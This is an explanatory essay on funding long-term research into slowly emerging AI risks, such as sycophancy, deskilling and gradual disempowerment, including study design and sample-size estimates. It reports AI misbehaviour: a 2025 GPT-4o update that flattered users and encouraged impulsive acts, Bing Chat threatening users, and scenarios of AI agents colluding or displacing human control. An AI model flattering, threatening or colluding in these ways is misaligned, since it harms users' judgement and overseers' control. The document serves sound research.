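# Funding Research and Testing for Slowly Emerging AI Risks

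## What are slowly emerging AI risks, and why is paying for research on them difficult?

A slowly emerging AI risk is a possible harm from artificial intelligence that builds up through many small effects or becomes visible only long after its cause. For example, a person falls out with a friend and asks an AI assistant whether the quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. The assistant acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events, without breaking any content rule. The person returns with another quarrel the next week, and again the week after. Over some months, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and its reassurance fits the person's existing view more and more closely. Other readings of events become harder to consider, even though a reviewer who checked any single reply would pass it.

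The case comes from *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), which offers it as an illustration, not as evidence that every assistant behaves this way. Some experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), in which American adults discussed personal problems for three weeks with chatbots that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Those with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement was most likely to do damage. They write that it is an open question whether the effect would grow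 or level off over months or years. Answering it would require funding for much longer studies.

### Accumulation, delay and scale

Risk researchers studied slow-developing risks before today's chatbots existed. *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015) described risks that are hard to notice at first, at least for non-experts, and that can end in an abrupt change with catastrophic consequences. AI harms can develop slowly in several ways, and they need not be catastrophic.

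Li and colleagues define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the "repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback" of exchanges between people and AI systems. This risk is more than the sum of small failures, because a claim can seem more credible the fifth time a user hears it, and details the user disclosed separately can reveal much more once a system combines them. Order also matters, since a request for information can be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant.

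Other harms appear after a delay, sometimes hidden at first by good results. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year of routine work with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved on a standard measure and the clinicians reported more confidence. After a few months, some of them began to worry. One said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers call these early changes "asymptomatic" because they did not show up in the usual performance figures, and report that they later developed into a loss of manual skill. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions with 42 professionals, so it is better evidence that clinicians noticed a change than of how much skill they lost.

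Some harms also appear only once AI is widely adopted. If hospitals, banks and schools all depend on the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Wide use can also make a rare problem occur often. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in fewer than one in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would host 100,000 of these daily. The finding concerns potential for harm because the researchers could seldom observe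 what users went on to believe or do.

One harm can have all of these features, so *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), a classification of AI harms, treats delay, compounding and scalability as properties that shape how a harm unfolds rather than as harms themselves. Each feature still affects study design differently. Harms that accumulate require repeated measurements of the same people, delayed harms require long follow-up, and studies of individuals may not detect the effects of wide adoption.

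### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The largest harms under discussion are existential, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to such an outcome. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

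Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route with climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. In this account, a disturbance in one place spreads through connected systems, feedback enlarges it, and past some threshold a small further push changes the state of the whole. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights all make one another worse. This is a thought experiment and makes no prediction about timing. If the hypothesis is right, an existential catastrophe could grow out of the ethical and social problems that many writers treat as a separate and lesser subject. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scenario, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture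 and the state.

Slow risks also include much smaller harms, such as a specialist losing a skill or a user coming to find friends a little less satisfying. These harms are worth studying even if civilisation is in no danger, so research on them does not depend on accepting the accumulative hypothesis.

### Why slow harms escape notice

Li and colleagues trace the difficulty of funding this research to salience, attribution and measurement. A risk is salient when people can picture it or point to evidence of it. A pandemic or a nuclear war is easy to imagine, and a dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves a text that an investigator can copy and inspect. A user's declining willingness to consider other views leaves no equally clear trace, and the user may not notice it either. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from chatbots, argues that a harm's timescale affects whether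 the person undergoing it can perceive it.

Searching for complaints is one way to look for harms that both pre-release analysis and incident records have missed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis of 5.7 million summaries of Reddit posts, covering 18 months, to extract 575,000 posts related to AI harm. These included recent complaints such as grief over the withdrawal of an AI companion. The method depends on people recognising that something has gone wrong and writing about it, so it may miss the least noticeable harms.

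Attribution means establishing what caused a change. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, faced this problem in a four-week trial with 981 people. Participants who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result does not establish that longer use made them lonelier. According to Li and colleagues, an updated version of the study found no significant effects from the randomly assigned conditions.

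Measurement is hard even when the cause is clear. A researcher has to choose an outcome, a baseline, a period of observation and a size of change that matters. An average may hide harm to one group, but searching through many subgroups can turn up differences that are due to chance. Some outcomes also lack an agreed definition. Bengio and colleagues note that this is true of human autonomy in dealings with AI, and that few long-term studies exist for many new patterns of use.

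Li and colleagues derive what they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis from these difficulties. They define a trajectory as a sequence of uses or decisions together with the changes in the people and systems involved. According to the thesis, safety work underestimates harms that depend on trajectories when it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. Li and colleagues warn in particular against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable.

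The paper's thesis is that a risk should not be assumed less important because it is less visible. The paper does not rank slow risks above existential threats or treat the two as equally severe. It also does not assume that long or repeated use is harmful, since good advice changes people too, and it cites evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness for a time. The thesis is persuasive as a warning about inference, but less well supported as a description of how the field divides its attention, because the paper argues from concepts and parallels with social media and does not count what safety researchers study.

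### The evidence dilemma

The main objection Li and colleagues consider is that studies of long-term use are expensive and may delay useful products. They reply that the evidence required should depend on the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need less study than a persistent personal adviser. This reply doesn't settle what to do while a long study is running.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also used the term and gave sudden leaps in AI capability as an example of how waiting could make a remedy impossible.

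Slow harms pose the dilemma even without a sudden leap. Direct evidence of a ten-year effect takes ten years to collect, and by then the product has changed many times. The lag affects short studies too. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old.

Researchers disagree about whether acting too early on AI risks is worse than acting too late. Some want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that such a standard favours harms that are easy to measure, and notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. The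 disagreement is much sharper over restrictions on products than over research, since a government can end a grant more easily than it can undo an industry-wide rule.

Paying for research does not fully remove the dilemma, because funders must choose topics before they know which harms are real. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, concedes that work on future problems may produce remedies that prove infeasible or unnecessary, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. That argument is less useful for a slow harm whose severity is unknown. A funder might pay for years of research on an effect that turns out to be trivial, although a well-designed study that found no effect would still be valuable.

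Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. A company pays for a study now, but much of the benefit comes later and goes to other people.

### Foundational research and testing

Two kinds of work need funding, and a funder can support one without the other. Foundational research develops the concepts, causal explanations and measures that later tests and safeguards depend on. A testing programme applies such measures in a planned series of trials or evaluations to find out what particular systems do. Sharma and colleagues had to do some foundational research before they could look for warning signs of disempowerment in conversations. They defined disempowerment in terms of inaccurate beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions at odds with a person's values.

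An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 illustrates the problem of keeping research separate from release testing. The company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and it began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests before release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the release process, which included no specific test for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how interactions evolve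 over time. OpenAI caught this fault quickly because the change was abrupt, and a similar change spread over a year might have attracted much less notice.

### Who pays and who decides

Money for both kinds of work comes from AI companies, governments and philanthropy (foundations and individual donors). Knowing who pays for a study only partly shows who controls it, because the funder may not be the organisation that chooses the question, holds the data, or decides whether and when to publish the results. One organisation may fill all four roles, or they may be split among as many as four.

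The studies above differ in who held these powers. The US Army supported the paper by Li and colleagues, which is mostly about everyday conversations between civilians and chatbots. The trial by Fang and colleagues had seven authors from the MIT Media Lab, a university laboratory, and four from OpenAI, which makes the product they studied. Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute provided much of the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues, while the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

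Restricted access to data can limit a study no matter who funds it. Companies hold the records of how people use their assistants, and Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to these records hinders independent research. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, could analyse conversations on a scale that few outsiders could match, but privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they could not follow one person across months of use. More grants alone would not solve this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI risk, and it asks policymakers to establish developer reporting that would give researchers evidence.

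Control of publication matters most when the findings are unwelcome. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some of its users. Microsoft was able to investigate and fixed the faults but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, so outside researchers had no way to learn what it found.

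## What does the research need to find out?

Funders of a multi-year study have to decide at the start what it will measure. A worry about AI can guide that decision only if it includes a cause, an observable effect, and the time the effect should take to appear. Some possible result must also count against the worry, or no study could settle it. Existing research agendas meet these conditions to different degrees. Researchers could start measuring loss of skill now. Gradual disempowerment is the broadest agenda, and researchers have not agreed on how to define the influence that people would lose under it.

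### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. They also argue to machine-learning researchers that this could happen, in a conference paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems need human labour and thought to run. An employer has to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a government that ruins its population loses taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

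AI could weaken both forms of influence. In the economy, firms that replace workers with cheaper and more capable AI outcompete firms that do not. Wages shrink as a share of income, so ordinary people do a smaller share of the spending, and firms have less reason to make what those people want. Managers also hand more decisions to AI, because a company that waits for human approval moves more slowly than its rivals.

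Culture has so far depended on people to carry it, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. If AI systems write much of what people read and provide much of their company, ideas can spread without that check, including the idea that AI should have more control.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do. If its police and armed forces are automated, it also has less to fear from a revolt.

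Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to stop. If voters asked the state to protect jobs, for example, companies that profit from automation would spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and success would let them automate further. Governments that relied on AI revenue would have their own reasons to allow this. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI would also pursue those outcomes more effectively than people do.

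Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that this could end in extinction. They distinguish a relative loss, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence falls, from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer get what they need to live. Permanence is the hardest part of the claim to establish. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to regain it. So measuring a fall in influence would not be enough to confirm the argument, and evidence that people can take decisions back from AI would count against it.

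### The research its authors call for

Kulveit and colleagues first ask for ways to detect the process. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of output, separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political measures include AI's role in lawmaking, legal processes and security forces, as well as the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also want to know how influence in one area turns into influence in another.

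Harder questions, as summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), include how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, where the tipping points are beyond which human influence is in critical danger, and how well interventions work. Possible interventions include requirements for human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also call for a theory of how to keep a whole civilisation of interacting systems serving people, because they think making individual AI models follow their developers' intentions would not be enough.

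*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), by Raymond Douglas, lists specific projects. Historians could study how power moved during the decline of Britain's aristocracy or the Meiji Restoration in Japan. Economists could examine when property rights have broken down in the past, and computer scientists could simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents. Douglas expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these projects in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that little work existed in May 2025.

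### Would everyone lose influence?

In rough notes titled *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that automation could strip most people of influence but doubts that it would disempower everyone. He argues that if AI ends wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest for them. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned and share it out. People who still owned companies or held office would have strong reasons to prevent their own disempowerment, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world where developers had learned to make AI do what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

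This objection relies on ownership remaining secure. A share in a company is valuable only while a state enforces the shareholder's rights, and the state is one of the institutions whose behaviour is in question. Douglas expects property rights not to hold by default, and complains that many existing models assume they will. Davidson also constructed a stronger version of the opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty companies and several blocs of countries compete, and AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power gives its users an advantage. People then adopt beliefs that justify using it.

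Davidson also argues that if the problem develops gradually, the work can wait, because society will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have better tools for dealing with it. That is true only if clear signs appear while people can still act on them, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave out social processes that have shaped the spread of earlier technologies. The only feedback both accounts describe makes the risk worse. A fuller account would include feedback that slows it down, as when layoffs lead to protests, and protests lead to laws that limit further layoffs.

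Part of the omission concerns how people interpret events. Customers who believe a healthy bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and public beliefs about AI could have real consequences in the same way. People also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. Some people may grow attached to AI companions while others resent systems that limit their freedom, and the two groups could become political opponents. The "social singularity" of the title is a point at which the expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before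 such AI exists.

The charge that the original argument treats the public as passive is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that organisations that hold back would lose to those that do not, and that companies and states could use power from one area to weaken opposition in another. They also expect automated security forces to make revolt less effective. Votes, strikes and boycotts are the kind of feedback Jedlička wants to include, but the original argument is that they lose their force once institutions stop needing the people who use them. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed them to write scripts.

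Jedlička's historical cases leave the central question open because they come from societies that ran on human labour. The point about differences between countries is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as global, which requires competition to eventually force cautious countries to follow the others. Their paper does not show how strong that pressure would be.

Jedlička also makes large concessions. The paper does not offer a complete predictive model, and Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. A failed uprising might even strengthen the existing order. The critique is persuasive against the idea of a smooth, uniform decline, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

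Researchers could test the two accounts by tracking opposition as the need for human labour falls. They could record strikes, lawsuits and campaigns against particular uses of AI in many industries, and estimate how much of each industry's work AI can already do. If opponents kept winning lasting limits in highly automated industries, that would support Jedlička, whereas fewer wins as workers became easier to replace would support Kulveit and colleagues. The comparison should follow the same industries over time, because people may protest most where they are already losing.

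Researchers could also track rules that require human involvement. If countries keep such rules for many years while their neighbours automate, competition is weaker than the original argument supposes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of relations between unequal partners. In the model, institutions can protect the weaker party by making the stronger one suffer losses from conflict, but they last only while those losses are large relative to what the AI can produce. Researchers could look for the equivalent in real disputes by comparing what a company or government loses by overriding the public with what it gains.

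Both accounts expect people to have leverage while employers and governments still need them, so successful resistance today would not show which account is right. Past cases of governments that could do without their citizens' taxes are therefore more informative than they might seem. Douglas's list includes Norway, which has large oil revenues but did not come to live off them.

### Narrower agendas

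The other agendas cover narrower questions, and several supply parts of the larger argument. Most of the periods in the table are rough estimates. The five-year figure comes from Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), which describes it as plausible that steps towards concentrated power could become hard to reverse within that time.

| Agenda | Causal question | Candidate measure | When an effect could appear | Result that would count against the worry |
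|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Do institutions serve people less well as they need less human labour and cooperation? | How often public preferences change decisions, in more and less automated institutions | Years to decades | Public influence holds steady in the most automated institutions |
| Dependence and loss of skill | Does regular use of AI reduce what people can do or decide without it? | Repeated unaided tests of AI users and a comparison group | Weeks to years | Unaided performance holds, or recovers quickly after a break |
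| Jobs and income | Does AI reduce people's earnings and their share of national income? | Pay by occupation; labour's share of income; ownership of capital | Months for hiring, years for income shares | Displaced workers find similar pay, and income stays as widely spread |
| Shared knowledge and culture | Does AI-generated content narrow or distort what people believe and create? | Accuracy and variety of beliefs at different levels of exposure | Months to decades | Accuracy and variety hold as exposure rises |
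| Concentration of power | Does AI let a small group act without the cooperation of others? | Number of people able to block a major decision | Within five years | Courts, legislatures and staff can still stop such decisions |
| Interactions among AI agents | Do agents that behave well alone cause harm together? | Rates of collusion and simultaneous failure as the number of agents grows | Seconds to years | Rates do not rise with the number of agents |
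| Model behaviour over long use | Does an assistant treat a user differently after months of contact? | Answers to the same questions from new and long-used accounts | Weeks to months | Long-used accounts give equally accurate and candid answers |

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. A study of doctors should therefore test whether they can still catch an AI system's errors, as well as how well they work without it.

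The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* extends the question to whole sectors, which might be unprepared if an AI system suddenly became unavailable. It also lists relying too little on AI as a problem. A good measure would count both the wrong advice people accept and the correct advice they reject. If it counted only the wrong advice they accept, a worker who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score.

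The right measure of AI's effect on jobs depends on which harm researchers are studying. Pay and employment show whether workers are worse off. The gradual disempowerment argument is about power, so testing it would also need data on labour's share of income and on who owns the capital that earns the rest. If ownership spread more widely as wages fell, Davidson's objection would be stronger. Researchers also have to separate AI's effects from other causes of layoffs, although Jedlička notes that public reaction may depend more on what people blame than on the true cause.

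The main dispute about culture is whether audiences can keep content producers in check. Davidson expects people with money to keep choosing content that is good for them, and others to copy those who visibly do well. But people's tastes depend partly on what they have already seen. Drawing on social-media research, Li and colleagues argue that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using only records of what people choose, but they could do so with an experiment that varies what people see at first and then offers everyone the same options. Counting AI-generated articles is much easier, but it measures only supply.

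Concentration of power differs from gradual disempowerment in who ends up in control. Longview Philanthropy is concerned that a small group could gain durable control over everyone else's lives, and describes several ways this could happen. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation a leader once needed. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, or build models, perhaps secretly, that serve their interests above the law. The average citizen might lose as much influence in these cases as in gradual disempowerment, so researchers also have to measure how much influence the most powerful people hold. Secrecy makes that difficult. Longview lists undisclosed agreements between governments and AI companies among the developments worth tracking.

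Tests of a single AI agent cannot reveal effects that arise only when many agents interact. The AI Security Institute asks how researchers could test theories of collusion between AI systems, and warns that financial tools could collude or set unfair prices even if nobody intended it. In a simulation, researchers can run the same agents alone, in pairs and in groups of hundreds, and see whether harm grows faster than the number of agents. Douglas suggests testing whether groups of AIs can escape arrangements that are stable but bad for all of them. Simulations greatly simplify real markets, so a reassuring result from one would be weaker evidence than several years of records from a real market.

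Assistants could also change how they treat a particular person. Li and colleagues suggest that assistants may tighten the feedback loop between what users say and what they hear next, because assistants can write new text for each person, infer what lies behind a remark and remember earlier sessions. To test this hypothesis, a researcher could put the same questions to a new account and to one with six months of history. Both tests should take place on the same day, because a difference between tests run months apart might come from a model update.

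Large datasets do not remove this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not identify the cause. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, for instance, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, so a company that trained its models on short-term approval might encourage more of them.

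### Questions that need theory first

Researchers can already measure most of what the narrower agendas need, including people's skill without AI, pay, collusion in simulations and the answers AI gives to different user accounts. But to measure the displacement of human influence, they must first define influence and decide when help from AI becomes replacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and says longitudinal studies should become more useful as the concept gets clearer.

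*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses 0 to mean no meaningful human agency and 1 to mean strong and effective influence. So far this is shorthand that doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, and any score would depend on a judgement about which forms of influence matter.

Models cannot make up for missing measurements either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how long it would take for a loss of institutional capacity to become irreversible. The estimate depends heavily on how fast capacity erodes, which nobody has measured in the institutions concerned. Sahoo assumes a rate of 8% a year and also tests rates from 3% to 15%. On its own, a steady 8% loss would halve an institution's capacity in a little over eight years, compared with about 23 years at 3% and just over four at 15%. The 8% figure draws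 on older studies of organisations and on a study that reported skill losses of 10–15% a month, which would compound to more than 70% in a year.

Collecting imperfect data now, before there is a complete theory, would give later researchers a baseline that they could not go back and collect. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the gradual disempowerment argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today. If they do not, a low score ten years from now might reflect a problem that already exists. The AI Security Institute reports that most critical infrastructure lacks both standard ways to monitor AI use and indicators of its structural effects.

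The theoretical work may also have few natural sponsors. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that leading AI companies do not benefit when their researchers engage deeply with these arguments, because the companies' plans rely on technical influence that may not be enough.

### From a vague worry to an indicator

To study whether people are losing influence over public decisions, for example, a researcher could begin with a type of decision that leaves good records, such as a public consultation, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before it issues the final one. Sharma and colleagues describe a person who values a forest but has little time, and asks an AI assistant to write a comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's view, they have lost influence before any official reads it. They can also lose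 influence later, such as when the agency uses AI to summarise the comments and the summary omits their point.

An indicator can cover both steps. Let F be the fraction of commenters whose submitted text matches the position they give in a follow-up interview. Let R be the fraction of these accurate comments whose main request the agency adopts between the draft and the final rule. The indicator is then

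I = F × R,

which is the fraction of all commenters who said what they meant and got what they asked for. If F falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while R stays at 0.20, I falls from 0.19 to 0.16. If the agency adopted inaccurate comments at the same rate as accurate ones, its own records would show no change.

To find out whether the agency's software caused a fall, the researcher needs to compare agencies that start using AI to process comments early with similar agencies that do not yet use it. Suppose that over three years I falls from 0.19 to 0.14 in the first group and from 0.19 to 0.17 in the second. The estimated effect is (0.14 − 0.19) − (0.17 − 0.19) = −0.03, a loss of three percentage points. This assumes that I would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the software. Agencies could provide better evidence by choosing at random which consultations use the software. People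 who write to either group may use AI assistants, and the comparison cancels out any loss that both groups share, so the researcher should also report F separately.

An estimate near zero would count against the worry for this type of decision, if the study were large enough. With figures like these, ruling out a loss of three points would take about 2,400 interviews per group in each period, or nearly 10,000 in all. Ruling out a loss of one point would take nine times as many. A real study would probably need more interviews in either case, because these calculations assume that commenters are independent of one another.

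The indicator misses people who never comment, and it doesn't measure who decides which questions go to consultation. An average could stay level while companies gained influence and residents lost it. A higher score is not always better, because an agency would have made some of the requested changes anyway and should refuse others. If an assistant changed what people wanted before they wrote, their comments would still match their stated positions, and the indicator would not detect any loss. It also doesn't measure whether people could regain lost influence. Douglas warns about acting on indicators in ways that turn them into targets, and an agency could easily raise its score on this one by accepting hundreds of trivial requests.

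## How can anyone test for harm that takes months or years to appear?

Even with a good indicator, a researcher needs a study design that can link changes in it to AI. There are five main options. Randomised trials are the best way to establish a cause, but the main chatbot trials so far have lasted only three or four weeks. Records of real conversations and observational studies of workers or patients can cover many more people or longer periods, but they usually leave the cause in doubt. Simulations and repeated tests of an AI system are quick, but they involve no people, so they can't measure harm to people directly. A programme on slow harms will usually need to combine several of these methods.

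### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people to different AI systems by chance, so the groups, or "arms", should be alike in every other way, including ways nobody measured. If the arms later differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how much work goes into a fair comparison. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults and divided them among an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, and no chatbot at all. They asked each person with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations about personal problems. All three chatbots ran on the same model, with the same instructions on tone and format. The model tended to flatter people by default, so the researchers added a second step to the neutral version that removed affirming language from its replies. They confirmed that the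 chatbots differed as intended by testing them in advance, having an AI model rate a sample of the conversations, and asking the participants.

At the end, people still preferred friends and family to the chatbot as a source of advice, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary, which lets researchers compare effects on different scales.) The drop in satisfaction with real-world social contact was about as large, at 0.20 standard deviations, but is weaker evidence because the researchers had registered that measure in advance as exploratory. They found no significant difference between the two chatbots on their other three main outcomes, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and inflated self-regard.

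Two other trials found no significant overall effect. Fang and colleagues compared text with two styles of voice for four weeks, and also varied the type of conversation. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing text-based word games. The games are a useful comparison because both groups spent the same time at a screen. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without a chatbot had no task between the first and last surveys, so any difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or from going over a problem 12 times.

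A trial can find no significant effect because there is none, or because it had too few participants to detect one. The last column below gives the smallest effect that each trial would detect four times out of five, assuming groups of equal size and a simple comparison at the end.

| Trial | Length | People | People per group | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
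| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 days | 183 | about 92 | 0.41 |
| Fang and colleagues, comparing text and voice | 4 weeks | 981 | about 327 | 0.22 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | about 341 | 0.21 |

The companion-chatbot trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on advice-seeking, and the trial of text and voice might have missed it too. Adjusting for people's starting scores improves these figures, but not enough to make an effect of 0.1 easy to detect.

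Trial length is a separate problem. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the change in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted. Of the feelings participants reported after each session, only the sense that the chatbot understood them grew over the course of the trial. The chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the trial could not detect harm that depends on an assistant remembering its user.

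### Sample size and cost

Researchers usually choose a sample size by fixing two error rates. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that if there is no effect, the study will wrongly report one in either direction 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if there is an effect of the chosen size, the study will detect it 80% of the time. To compare the averages of two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is

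n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. An effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people per arm. That effect would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, which few people would notice in themselves. It could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

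If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 1,570 / 0.7, or about 2,240 people per arm and 4,480 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions. If a one-year trial takes 25 hours of each person's time, pay at the same hourly rate would be $300 per person. A larger bonus might add $100, and recruitment fees, reminders and use of the AI model another $100, for a total of $500. At that illustrative cost, the trial would need $2.24 million, excluding researchers' pay. That is several times the £200,000 ceiling on the UK government's seed grants for this kind of work.

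Adjusting for people's scores at the start of the trial can reduce its cost. If those scores have a correlation of r with scores at the end, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need about 800 people per arm to finish rather than 1,570, and the cost would fall to roughly $1.1 million. The correlation will probably weaken as the study gets longer, so a study of several years would save less.

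The dropout figure may be optimistic. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the chatbot arms failed to complete all 12 sessions in three weeks. If the same proportion dropped out every three weeks, only about 5% would complete a full year. A longer study could hold sessions less often and let participants miss some. Recruiting extra people can keep the sample large enough, but the results will still be biased if people upset by a chatbot are the first to leave. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference in dropout between conditions.

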